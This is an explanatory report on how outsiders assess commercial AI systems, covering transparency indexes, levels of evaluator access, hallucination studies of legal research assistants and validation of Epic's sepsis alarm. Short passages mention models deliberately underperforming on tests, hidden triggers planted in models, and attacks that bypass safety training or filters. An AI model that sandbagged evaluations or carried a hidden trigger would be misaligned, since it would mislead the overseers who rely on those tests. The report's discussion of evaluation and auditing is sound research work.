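# Assessing the capabilities of commercial AI systems from outside: why it is hard and who can do it

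## What an outside observer can and cannot see of a commercial AI system

Companies sell AI systems, such as chatbots, coding assistants and programs that flag abnormal medical scans, by making claims about what those systems can do. An outside observer is anyone who assesses such a system without working for the company that makes or sells it, such as a hospital comparing two products, a university researcher or a government laboratory. The vendor holds most of the evidence an observer would want. It also writes the terms of use, which may restrict what customers test and publish.

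An assessor usually tries to establish a system's capability, meaning what it can do under stated conditions. How often the system does it in ordinary use is harder to see from outside, because the vendor keeps the usage records.

### Model, system and endpoint

Suppose a traveller asks the chat assistant on an airline's website whether a delayed flight entitles her to a refund. The assistant runs on a model, a trained network that takes in text and produces more text. A fixed set of numbers, called weights, defines the model. The airline probably did not train the model; it rents the model and builds a system around it. That system includes instructions the traveller never sees, a search tool for the refund rules, a filter that blocks some answers, and settings such as how long the model may work on each question. Her message reaches the model through an endpoint, an internet address at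 which a host (the developer or a cloud company) serves the model to paying users.

If the assistant then quotes the wrong rule, the cause could be the model, an outdated page that the search tool found, the airline's instructions, or a hosting company that rounds off the model's weights to save money. The traveller cannot tell which. Someone who has tested the same model in another company's product cannot tell either, because the software around a model can change its performance a good deal even when the weights stay the same.

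Published rankings also blur the distinction between model and system. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey of models whose weights anyone can download, compares scores and prices and lists two closed models, Fable 5 and Sol, by name. According to a note, these two are "scored as deployed systems with fallbacks", so their scores measure systems in which a substitute takes over when the main model does not answer.

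### What the vendor knows

The vendor knows, or can find out, what text and images went into training. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the skill being tested. The vendor also has the version history, hidden instructions and usage logs, and knows how much computing is spent on each answer, which can affect the answer's quality. It also has the results of tests that went badly, including any runs it repeated until it got a better score.

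The best measure of how much of this reaches the public is an annual index from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored thirteen developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. Seven companies filled in their own reports. For the other six, the team searched public documents and had an AI agent search as well. Two people scored every item independently and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then contest the results or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

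The mean score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, and all three sell mainly to businesses. The best-known developers scored much lower: Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14.

The individual items are more informative to a would-be tester than the totals. Twelve of the thirteen companies published results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Only IBM and Writer stated how much computing and time their models need for a defined task. Every company kept a public change log, but six, including Amazon and Meta, published no protocol for naming and retiring versions, so a customer may struggle to know which version they are using. No company gave detailed figures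 on usage. A company earns the point for disclosing hidden instructions if it publishes the default instructions for a single sales channel, which is a low bar.

Releasing a model's weights does not solve this problem. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released their models' weights, yet scored below the mean. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data.

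The index has limits as a measure of transparency. A point shows that a company published specific information, but not that the information is true. The models scored date from the first half of 2025. The fall in the average from 58 the year before is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues rewrote the questions. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and nine stayed the same, and several became stricter. Two other changes are firmer signs of a decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team's own summary, reports that 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. AI21 Labs, a high scorer, stopped disclosing the training compute and energy use it had reported in 2024.

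### Levels of access

Some testers get more access than the public does. Black-box access lets testers send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access lets them inspect and change the system's weights and internal activity.

One common kind of grey-box information is the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question with probability 0.3. A black-box tester has to estimate this by asking the question repeatedly and counting the right answers. After 100 tries the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, and reducing it to one point takes 2,100 tries. A tester who can read the probability gets the figure for that wording of the question immediately.

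A tester needs information about the model and time to work, as well as access to the model itself. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these as three separate dimensions and combines them into access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes what the previous one provides.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What a tester can conclude |
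|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries before release; a version without safety training; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | Hidden instructions, available tools, broad subjects in the training data, the company's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Whether obvious weaknesses exist; basic assurance |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Further training on the tester's own data; control over how the model picks words; word probabilities | Non-public tool settings; a detailed account of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | A more reliable upper estimate of capability; how well safeguards hold under targeted attack |
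| AL3 (white-box) | Internal activity; training with custom objectives; the filters themselves | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | The closest estimate of the ceiling; whether the company's reported results hold up; signs of deliberate underperformance |

An ordinary customer has less access than the lowest level in this table. Subscribers use the model with its filters on, and often with a cap on the number of queries, so they learn how the product behaves but not what the underlying model could do.

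The twenty days come from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that companies can sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. In practice, evaluators have had less time. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A short window also makes the other dimensions of access less useful, since nobody can absorb a thick file of internal reports in five days. One dimension cannot fully replace another either. For example, a hidden trigger planted in a model is very hard to find through queries alone, even for a tester who has the complete training data.

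These levels are a proposal based on the group's own reading of the Code. The top level was also largely untried as of January 2026, when no outside evaluator had piloted white-box testing on a closed commercial model. The evidence that such testing is accurate therefore comes from experiments on open models.

### Is black-box testing enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for giving auditors more than the ability to query a system. An audit here is an outside check of a company's systems or claims against a stated standard. The core of the argument is that queries can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can guarantee that none does without further assumptions. If 1,000 questions drawn at random from ordinary use produce no failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that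 the failure rate on such questions is below about 0.3%. That result is no evidence about a question an attacker writes specifically to cause a failure.

They also object on practical grounds that a black-box auditor cannot separate the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the flaw. White-box methods offer ways around these problems. An auditor can use the network's gradients, which show how a small change in input shifts the output, to search for inputs that make it fail. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, began as white-box attacks that researchers developed on open models and then transferred. An auditor can also train the model further to see whether an ability that safety training suppressed comes back, and a few examples are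 often enough to restore it.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter users by matching their politics. A black-box auditor can only collect answers and look for slanted ones, while a white-box auditor can test whether the user's politics can be detected in the model's internal activity. If a classifier trained on that activity cannot tell conservative users from liberal ones, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. This inference depends on how good the classifier is, and Casper and colleagues grant that such methods are imperfect. They also argue for "outside-the-box" access to documents, data and internal test results, and want every audit report to state what access the auditors had.

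Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, go further, likening black-box testing to biology without a microscope and saying that it mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. The second claim seems too strong, because a tester who marks a model's answers against a key does not rely on what the model says about itself.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access, which it treats as the minimum that any informative audit requires. Black-box testing produces results from the actual system under audit, works regardless of what is inside the system, and carries a lower risk of leaks. Whether it is enough depends on the question. A law firm that wants to know how often a research tool invents a court case needs only the tool and a set of questions with known answers, and access to the weights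 would add little. A government that wants to rule out that a model could help someone make a pathogen is trying to prove that a capability is absent, and for that purpose the objections of Casper and colleagues are hard to answer.

### Why companies refuse more

Companies have three main reasons for refusing outsiders access: trade secrets, security and privacy. Trade secrets are a real concern because researchers have shown that word probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and an evaluator who works for several developers may carry know-how from one to the next. The security concern is that criminals could use a version of the model without refusals, or a report listing the weaknesses in its filters. Privacy is at risk because training data and usage logs can contain personal information, some of which an attacker may be able to reconstruct from a model's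 outputs, as Tlaie and Farrell describe. Outside testing also takes up staff time and can delay a release.

Companies also have less flattering reasons to withhold information. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about training data, and that disclosing risks exposes companies to liability. One company declined to take part in their index, saying that this kind of transparency does not suit firms that sell to businesses, though such firms took the top three places. While lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that checking inputs and outputs would always be among the better alternatives to reading source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

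Other industries let inspectors in and manage the risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, and financial auditors work under legally binding confidentiality rules. An AI company could run the tester's code on its own servers so that the weights never leave, or let the tester develop the code on a mock model first. These arrangements are not ready for routine use. Charnock and colleagues concede that the privacy-preserving tools are still too slow and cumbersome at scale, and Tlaie and Farrell consider on-site evaluation preferable but not currently feasible.

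Security is a good reason to withhold weights and details of dangerous capabilities, but a much weaker one to withhold a versioning protocol or the prompts behind an advertised score. IBM's transparency score of 95 shows that near-complete disclosure is possible, although IBM had less to lose than most companies because it gives its weights away and put the cost of one Granite model at only $10 million.

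### Three kinds of claim

How much access an assessor needs depends on what the vendor has claimed. A vendor may report a score on a test, claim a general ability, or promise that a product will suit a buyer's task.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) gives policymakers three steps for checking a claim about an AI system. The first is to decide whether the claim concerns a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct, an abstraction such as intelligence, which cannot. The second is to state the claim exactly, and the third is to check whether the evidence supports that claim or only a narrower one. A model's accuracy at arithmetic, for example, supports the claim that it can serve as a calculator but gives little support to the claim that it is intelligent.

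The guide's main example is GPQA, a respected set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. An outsider can check a model's percentage score on GPQA given the same questions, prompts, settings and model version. "Graduate-level reasoning" is a construct, which has to be inferred from such scores. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the guide, objects to claims of general reasoning that rest on exam questions of this sort. The objection holds even if the model does reason well, because it concerns the inference. Supporting the larger claim requires varied tests and an argument that together they sample the ability.

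A published test score may not show whether a system suits a buyer's task. The buyer's questions may differ from the test's in wording, subject or language, and the score may describe the model alone rather than the full system the buyer will use. A buyer can learn more about a system's fitness for the task from a black-box trial on their own cases than from any amount of access to the model's weights.

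### Who does the assessing

Buyers such as hospitals and law firms try products on their own cases, usually through an ordinary account. Academic researchers compare products using published methods, mostly as paying customers too. Benchmark and leaderboard operators give many models the same questions and rank them. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test some models before release, by agreement with the developer. Government institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do similar work and have received non-public details of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety filters. Auditors use confidential information to check a company against a stated standard. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside an AI company and have access to some of its internal systems.

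## Legal research assistants sold as free of invented citations

In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. Researchers call such errors hallucinations. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. By the end of that year both were selling AI assistants that they said avoided such errors. An outsider with an account could check this claim, because the assistants cite their sources and a lawyer can look them up.

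### What the companies promised

Casetext, a start-up whose CoCounsel assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4, said in 2023 that CoCounsel "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'". Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext for $650 million, said of its own Westlaw tool, "We avoid [hallucinations] by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations" and later said they were 100% hallucination-free. Magesh, Surani and colleagues collected these statements in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) and found that none of the companies had published evidence for them.

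The companies were confident because their products used retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A RAG system searches a database for documents that seem relevant to the question, then gives them to the model with the question so that it can answer from their text. If a lawyer asks when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the system finds the case and reads the year from it. The method is less reliable when the search returns a rule from the wrong state or a judgment that a higher court has since overruled. Such a document can closely match the wording of the question without being the law that applies.

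### The Stanford and Yale study

Magesh and colleagues, a team from Stanford and Yale, wrote 202 queries and registered them publicly on March 22, 2024, before running the evaluation. Preregistration stops researchers from choosing questions after seeing which ones a product gets wrong. The team later reworded a few queries but says that excluding them hardly changes the results.

| Type of query | Number | Example |
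|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Bar exam questions; what a court decided in a named case |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which absorbing sunlight meant for someone's solar panels counts as theft |

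The team pasted each query into a new conversation and graded the answer, both by hand. An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and its citations supported it. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its key statements. It counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. For example, an answer that says the Constitution protects same-sex marriage and cites *Obergefell v. Hodges* is accurate. The same answer with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, counts as hallucinated, even though the statement is true and the case is real.

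Grading these answers takes judgment, so a fourth grader checked its consistency by scoring 48 of them without seeing the first three graders' marks. The fourth grader agreed with the others on 41 of the 48 (85.4%). Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.77. That is good for a legal task, but trained graders still disagreed on about one answer in seven.

The natural rival to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI was Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which Thomson Reuters sold to law firms but had not made generally available for teaching and research. The company refused the team's three requests to use it, so the team instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, which searches only guides and articles written by the company's own lawyers. In the first version of the study, released in May 2024, Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of queries and Ask Practical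 Law AI on 18%.

Critics objected that this compared two different kinds of product. LawSites, a legal technology news site, reported that Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker had asked the Westlaw tool one of the study's illustrative questions, why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, and that the tool correctly replied that she had not. Thomson Reuters said that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for primary legal research. LexisNexis used the comparison in its advertising, saying in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that its product gave accurate answers at more than three times its rival's rate.

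Thomson Reuters then gave the team access to the Westlaw tool, and the team ran the queries between May 23 and 27. The tool's result on Lambert's single question was a poor predictor of its results on the other queries. The results below are for the products as of spring 2024. The last column is calculated by dividing figures in the other columns.

| Product (2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
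|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database. Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it declined to answer so often.

The tools also displayed the documents they had retrieved, which let the team work out likely causes of the hallucinations. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of those from Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's tool more often retrieved suitable documents but misinterpreted them, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. One of its answers described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which a state court cannot do. Answer length probably mattered too, because a longer answer has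 more room for at least one error. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI.

### How the vendors replied

Jeffrey Pfeifer, chief product officer of LexisNexis's legal business, told LawSites that the company's own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate and that an upgrade released in late April addressed many of the problems. He repeated that Lexis+ AI "delivers hallucination-free linked legal citations" and explained that "linked" means the user can click through to the source. If a citation has no link, the system could not validate it.

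This promise is much narrower than a lawyer might assume. It covers whether the cited document exists, not whether it supports the answer, and an invented citation without a link would not break it. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real Virginia case that a different judge had decided. They point out that a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer and still be "hallucination-free" in this sense. They also mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases dated 2025, which would break even this narrow promise if the citations were linked.

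A guarantee that cited cases exist still has some value. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reports more than four hundred court cases worldwide involving material fabricated by AI, and most of the reported incidents came from consumer chatbots rather than legal research platforms. But a fake case is the easiest error to catch, because a lawyer who searches for it will find nothing. Someone has to read a real case to notice that it was cited for the wrong proposition.

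Thomson Reuters disputed the numbers in a published reply. Mike Dahn, its head of Westlaw product management, wrote that internal tests showed the Westlaw tool to be about 90% accurate "based on how our customers use it". Two lawyers graded each answer in those tests, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study found more errors partly because it included types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

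Chance cannot account for the gap between 90% and 42%. A tool with 90% accuracy on these queries would have answered about 182 accurately, and Westlaw's answered about 85. The mix of questions does not obviously account for the gap either. The types least like everyday research are probably false premise and factual recall, which together make up 52 queries. Even if all 85 accurate answers came from the other 150 queries, the tool's accuracy on those would be only 57%.

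Two likely explanations remain. Customers may ask much easier questions than the study did, even within general research, or the company's lawyers may have accepted answers that the Stanford graders would have failed. Dahn's reply included neither the test questions nor a definition of accuracy, so an outsider cannot tell which. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) concluded that perhaps only a product's users can settle the matter, by trying it on real work.

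Dahn has a point about the 33% figure, since Magesh and colleagues deliberately made their queries hard and say the figure does not estimate how often hallucinations occur in ordinary use. Only the vendors know what lawyers ask. But the study does show that RAG had not eliminated hallucinations, although the advertising had implied that it had.

### How much 202 questions can show

A buyer who reads "17%" and "33%" needs to know how much chance could have affected those numbers. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. For Lexis+ AI, the standard error is √(0.17 × 0.83/202), or 2.6 percentage points, which gives an interval of 12% to 22%. For Westlaw, the standard error is 3.3 points, which gives an interval of 27% to 39%.

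The gap between the two tools is 16 points, with a standard error of √(2.6² + 3.3²), or 4.2 points. If both tools had the same underlying rate, a gap this large would appear in about two of 10,000 studies. The difference in 2024 was therefore almost certainly real for questions like these, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 24 points.

Scores on smaller groups of questions are much less precise. With 22 false-premise queries, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way, so the study cannot reliably rank tools with similar scores in that category.

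Most purchasing decisions turn on smaller gaps. Suppose one product hallucinates on 17% of a firm's questions and another on 22%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of questions needed for each product is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.17 × 0.83 + 0.22 × 0.78) / 0.05² ≈ 980.

If the rates were 33% and 38%, the firm would need about 1,430 questions each. With 202, it would detect the 5-point gap only about one time in four.

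Asking both products the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. If the two products received different verdicts on 15% of the questions, about 470 questions would be enough. At fifteen minutes per answer, a lawyer would still need 235 hours to check both products. Few small firms will spend that long, so they depend on published tests or on a short trial that can reveal only large differences.

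A larger sample does not make up for unrepresentative questions. Thomson Reuters (2025) advises buyers to match the subjects and difficulty of their test questions to the research they do. The advice is sound, though it also suits the company, which had objected to the Stanford queries.

### Reports from which a vendor can withdraw

Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, set out to publish the tests that buyers lacked. Its February 2025 report compared AI legal assistants with lawyers working without AI and covered seven tasks, including summarizing documents and answering questions about them. On document questions, Harvey's assistant scored 94.8%, Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel 89.6% and the lawyers 70.1%. An AI model graded the responses against reference answers from law firms, because grading by hand would have taken more than 400 hours.

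Vendors chose which tasks to enter and could withdraw from any before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from three tasks after Vals had written the report. Harvey and vLex, another legal research company, each withdrew from one. LexisNexis remained only in legal research, which Vals had decided to cover separately.

Vals AI's legal research report, *VLAIR* (2025), came out in October and did not include LexisNexis. It compared three smaller products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers on 200 questions, most contributed by large law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers blind, with at least two scoring each one. The vendors did not see the questions beforehand. In these respects the design was strong, though Vals disclosed that one or more participants were also its customers.

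The four products scored between 78% and 81% on accuracy, with ChatGPT at 80%. The lawyers scored 71%, according to LawSites' *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). With 200 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 5.5 points, so these scores don't reliably rank the four products. The nine-point lead over the lawyers is close to the smallest difference a test of this size can detect. The specialist products averaged 76% on the quality of their sources, compared with 70% for ChatGPT.

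The Vals study did not include results for the companies buyers most wanted to know about. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis confirmed to LawSites that they had not opted in, but gave no reason. A year earlier, Thomson Reuters (2024) had cited its participation in Vals's studies as evidence of its support for benchmarking. vLex took part but withdrew before publication, saying that the test was not designed for enterprise AI tools. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) suggests that a large vendor might also stay out because three months passed between testing and publication, and because a famous brand has more to lose from a narrow defeat than a start-up does.

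Withdrawal biases the published results even when every score is measured honestly. Suppose ten products would each be right 75% of the time in the long run. On a 200-question test, their scores would scatter around 75% with a standard error of about 3 points. If every vendor that scored below 75% withdrew, the remaining scores would average about 77.4%, although no product is better than another. Where products do differ, the weaker ones are more likely to be withdrawn and the bias is larger. Readers cannot correct the average because they cannot tell a company that withdrew after a low score from one that never entered.

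The companies that remain can then use the result in their marketing. Alexi (2025) announced that the report had validated its performance and added that many well-known companies had chosen not to participate.

General-purpose models are easier to compare because many are sold through programming interfaces. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026) lists scores for 149 models on a public set of legal reasoning tasks, and the top three in October 2026 were within 0.3 points of one another. However, these scores are for models rather than the systems that law firms buy.

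### Newer products and newer tests

The 2024 results are too old to guide a choice of product in late 2026. LexisNexis had already upgraded Lexis+ AI by the time the Stanford study appeared, and *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (Gillin, 2026) reported in August that Thomson Reuters now has its own model. Even so, a federal appeals court found mistakes in April 2026 in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026), which also warns against reading the 2024 findings as current. The case shows that errors remain possible, but a single brief can't be used to estimate how common they are.

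The most detailed independent test from 2026 covers a different feature of the same companies' products. Both sell tools that survey the law of all fifty states on a question, which can take weeks by hand. Afane and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier Stanford study or on related tools, tested them on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. The answer key came from a survey that US Department of Labor attorneys compile.

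Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. An ordinary RAG setup from an earlier study had scored 66%, and answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool said "yes" too often, and Lexis+ AI said it too rarely. Westlaw's found 91% of the laws in the answer key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong, so a lawyer using it would spend hours discarding irrelevant statutes. Lexis+ AI was right in 69% of the cases where it said "yes" but found only 29% of the laws.

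Lexis+ AI's answers also depended on which mode the team used. The team put 24 questions to both the full fifty-state survey and a mode limited to three states at a time. Twelve answers differed between the two, and accuracy was 66% in the full survey and 83% in the three-state mode, so a buyer who tested only one mode would have misjudged the other.

Several features of the test call for caution:

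- The team's own tool, STARA, was among those compared, and scored 83%.
- The official answer key was wrong in places. The team checked 181 laws that STARA had found and the key did not list, and 135 of them were real. Correcting for this raised STARA's score to 92%.
- The team did not make the same full correction for the commercial products. It would probably help Westlaw's tool, which tends to say "yes", and hurt Lexis+ AI, which tends to say "no".
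- Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per query, so the team had to shorten the background to each question.
- The 1,647 questions are variations on 40 types, all from one area of law, so they carry less information than 1,647 unrelated questions would.

The commercial tools' low scores are still hard to attribute to errors in the answer key. In a sample of three question types, the team checked 47 "yes" answers from Westlaw's tool that the key marked as wrong, and only five were right.

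Vendors now publish tests too. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes CoCoBench, Thomson Reuters' benchmark for its CoCounsel Legal product. Experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 tasks that would each take a lawyer about six hours. CoCounsel finished each task in under eight minutes, and on nearly 40% of them the attorneys preferred its work to the expert's reference answer.

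These tasks are closer to legal practice than a list of short questions. But Thomson Reuters chose them, and the example Alexander describes came from one of its own editors. With 50 tasks, a figure of 40% has a 95% interval of about 26% to 54%. The announcement includes no error rate, no count of how many of the other answers were worse than the reference, and no results for competitors.

It does, however, largely concede the argument over definitions. Alexander, who runs AI reliability for CoCounsel, writes that a real case cited for something it does not support can be more dangerous than a fabricated one, and CoCoBench checks for both. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for an even stricter standard, under which a citation has to support the claim in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and at the relevant stage of a case.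 A product that promises only that its citations are real would not meet either standard.

### Contracts that restrict testing

The Stanford study's sample was small partly because of contract terms. LexisNexis's 2023 terms of service prohibited programmatic access, so customers could not use software to send questions automatically. Magesh and colleagues give restricted access and the labor of grading as reasons they stopped at 202 queries. A ban on automation leaves outsiders with wider margins of error, though it can look like a routine security measure.

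Other contracts restrict what a customer may publish. Database companies have used such terms, known as DeWitt clauses, since the 1980s. They are named after David DeWitt, a University of Wisconsin computer scientist whose benchmark results displeased Oracle. Courts do not always uphold them. In 2003 a New York court barred the software company Network Associates from forbidding customers to publish reviews or test results without its consent. An academic may still comply with a clause rather than risk a lawsuit over whether it is valid. Vals's right of withdrawal has a similar effect by agreement, and outside evaluators who get early access to new models often sign confidentiality agreements.

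The large AI developers' terms restrict different activities. As of 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms barred reverse engineering, most automated use of their chat products and the use of outputs to build competing models. OpenAI's also barred bypassing its safety measures. A law firm that compares answers through a paid programming interface is unlikely to break these rules, but a researcher who tests a model's safeguards by trying to bypass them may well break them, and could lose the account needed to finish the study.

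In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two commitments to researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The legal commitment is not to sue these researchers, and the technical one is to protect their accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities vouch for them or by offering an independent appeal. Because people with bad intentions could claim to be researchers, the proposal relies on disclosure rules and outside vetting.

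The proposal depends on companies' consent, and it had not become a general legal protection in the United States by the end of 2025. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt this kind of research from the federal ban on circumventing digital locks. Many of the same researchers called again for a safe harbor in 2025.

A safe harbor would also have done little for the Stanford team in 2024, because it protects people who already have access to a product, and Thomson Reuters had declined to give the team access. The company granted it only after the team had published an unflattering result for another of its products.

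## Hospital AI tested after purchase and before it

Hospitals are better placed than law firms to check the AI they buy, because their records eventually show which patients had the condition a program is meant to detect. They can check before a product affects anyone's care, or after staff have come to rely on it. Hundreds of American hospitals installed a sepsis alarm from Epic Systems, a medical records company, before outsiders published a test of it. In Sweden, researchers ran a randomized trial of an AI that helps read mammograms before suggesting it for routine use.

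### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it, and early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold set by the hospital. By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

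Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published what they described as the first independent validation of the model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared the model's scores with the University of Michigan's records of 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the hospitalizations.

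Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. Epic's documents and related research gave figures of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

At the hospital's threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

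In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to Epic and the Michigan team measuring different things as sepsis. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted.

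Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. The choice of threshold affects the number of alerts but not the AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but could not have caught any of the missed cases. Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that customers' administrators could see the full formula.

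Epic had a better argument about 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics promptly. The researchers described these patients as only 7% of all sepsis cases. Epic told Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that staff might otherwise have missed them. Both descriptions fit the data. The model flagged one such patient for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much staff time each alert takes.

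### The revised model

The 2021 figures no longer apply to many hospitals. In November 2022 Epic released a second version, trained on a definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3 (signs of a suspected infection together with worsening organ function). Hospitals can retrain this version on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 organizations still used the original.

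The largest outside test of the new version is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the 2021 study. It covers 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model locally. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, and the original's from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own tests of the new version had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside results agreed with the vendor's figures. For the cases the new version caught, the median warning time ranged from about two hours at one site to ten at another.

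This study came out more than three years after the release, when hundreds of hospitals already relied on the product. Testing so late makes the results harder to interpret. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and researchers use those orders to help identify sepsis in the records. The alert can therefore make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis, which makes the prediction look correct. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. They found that sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels, which makes a large distortion less likely.

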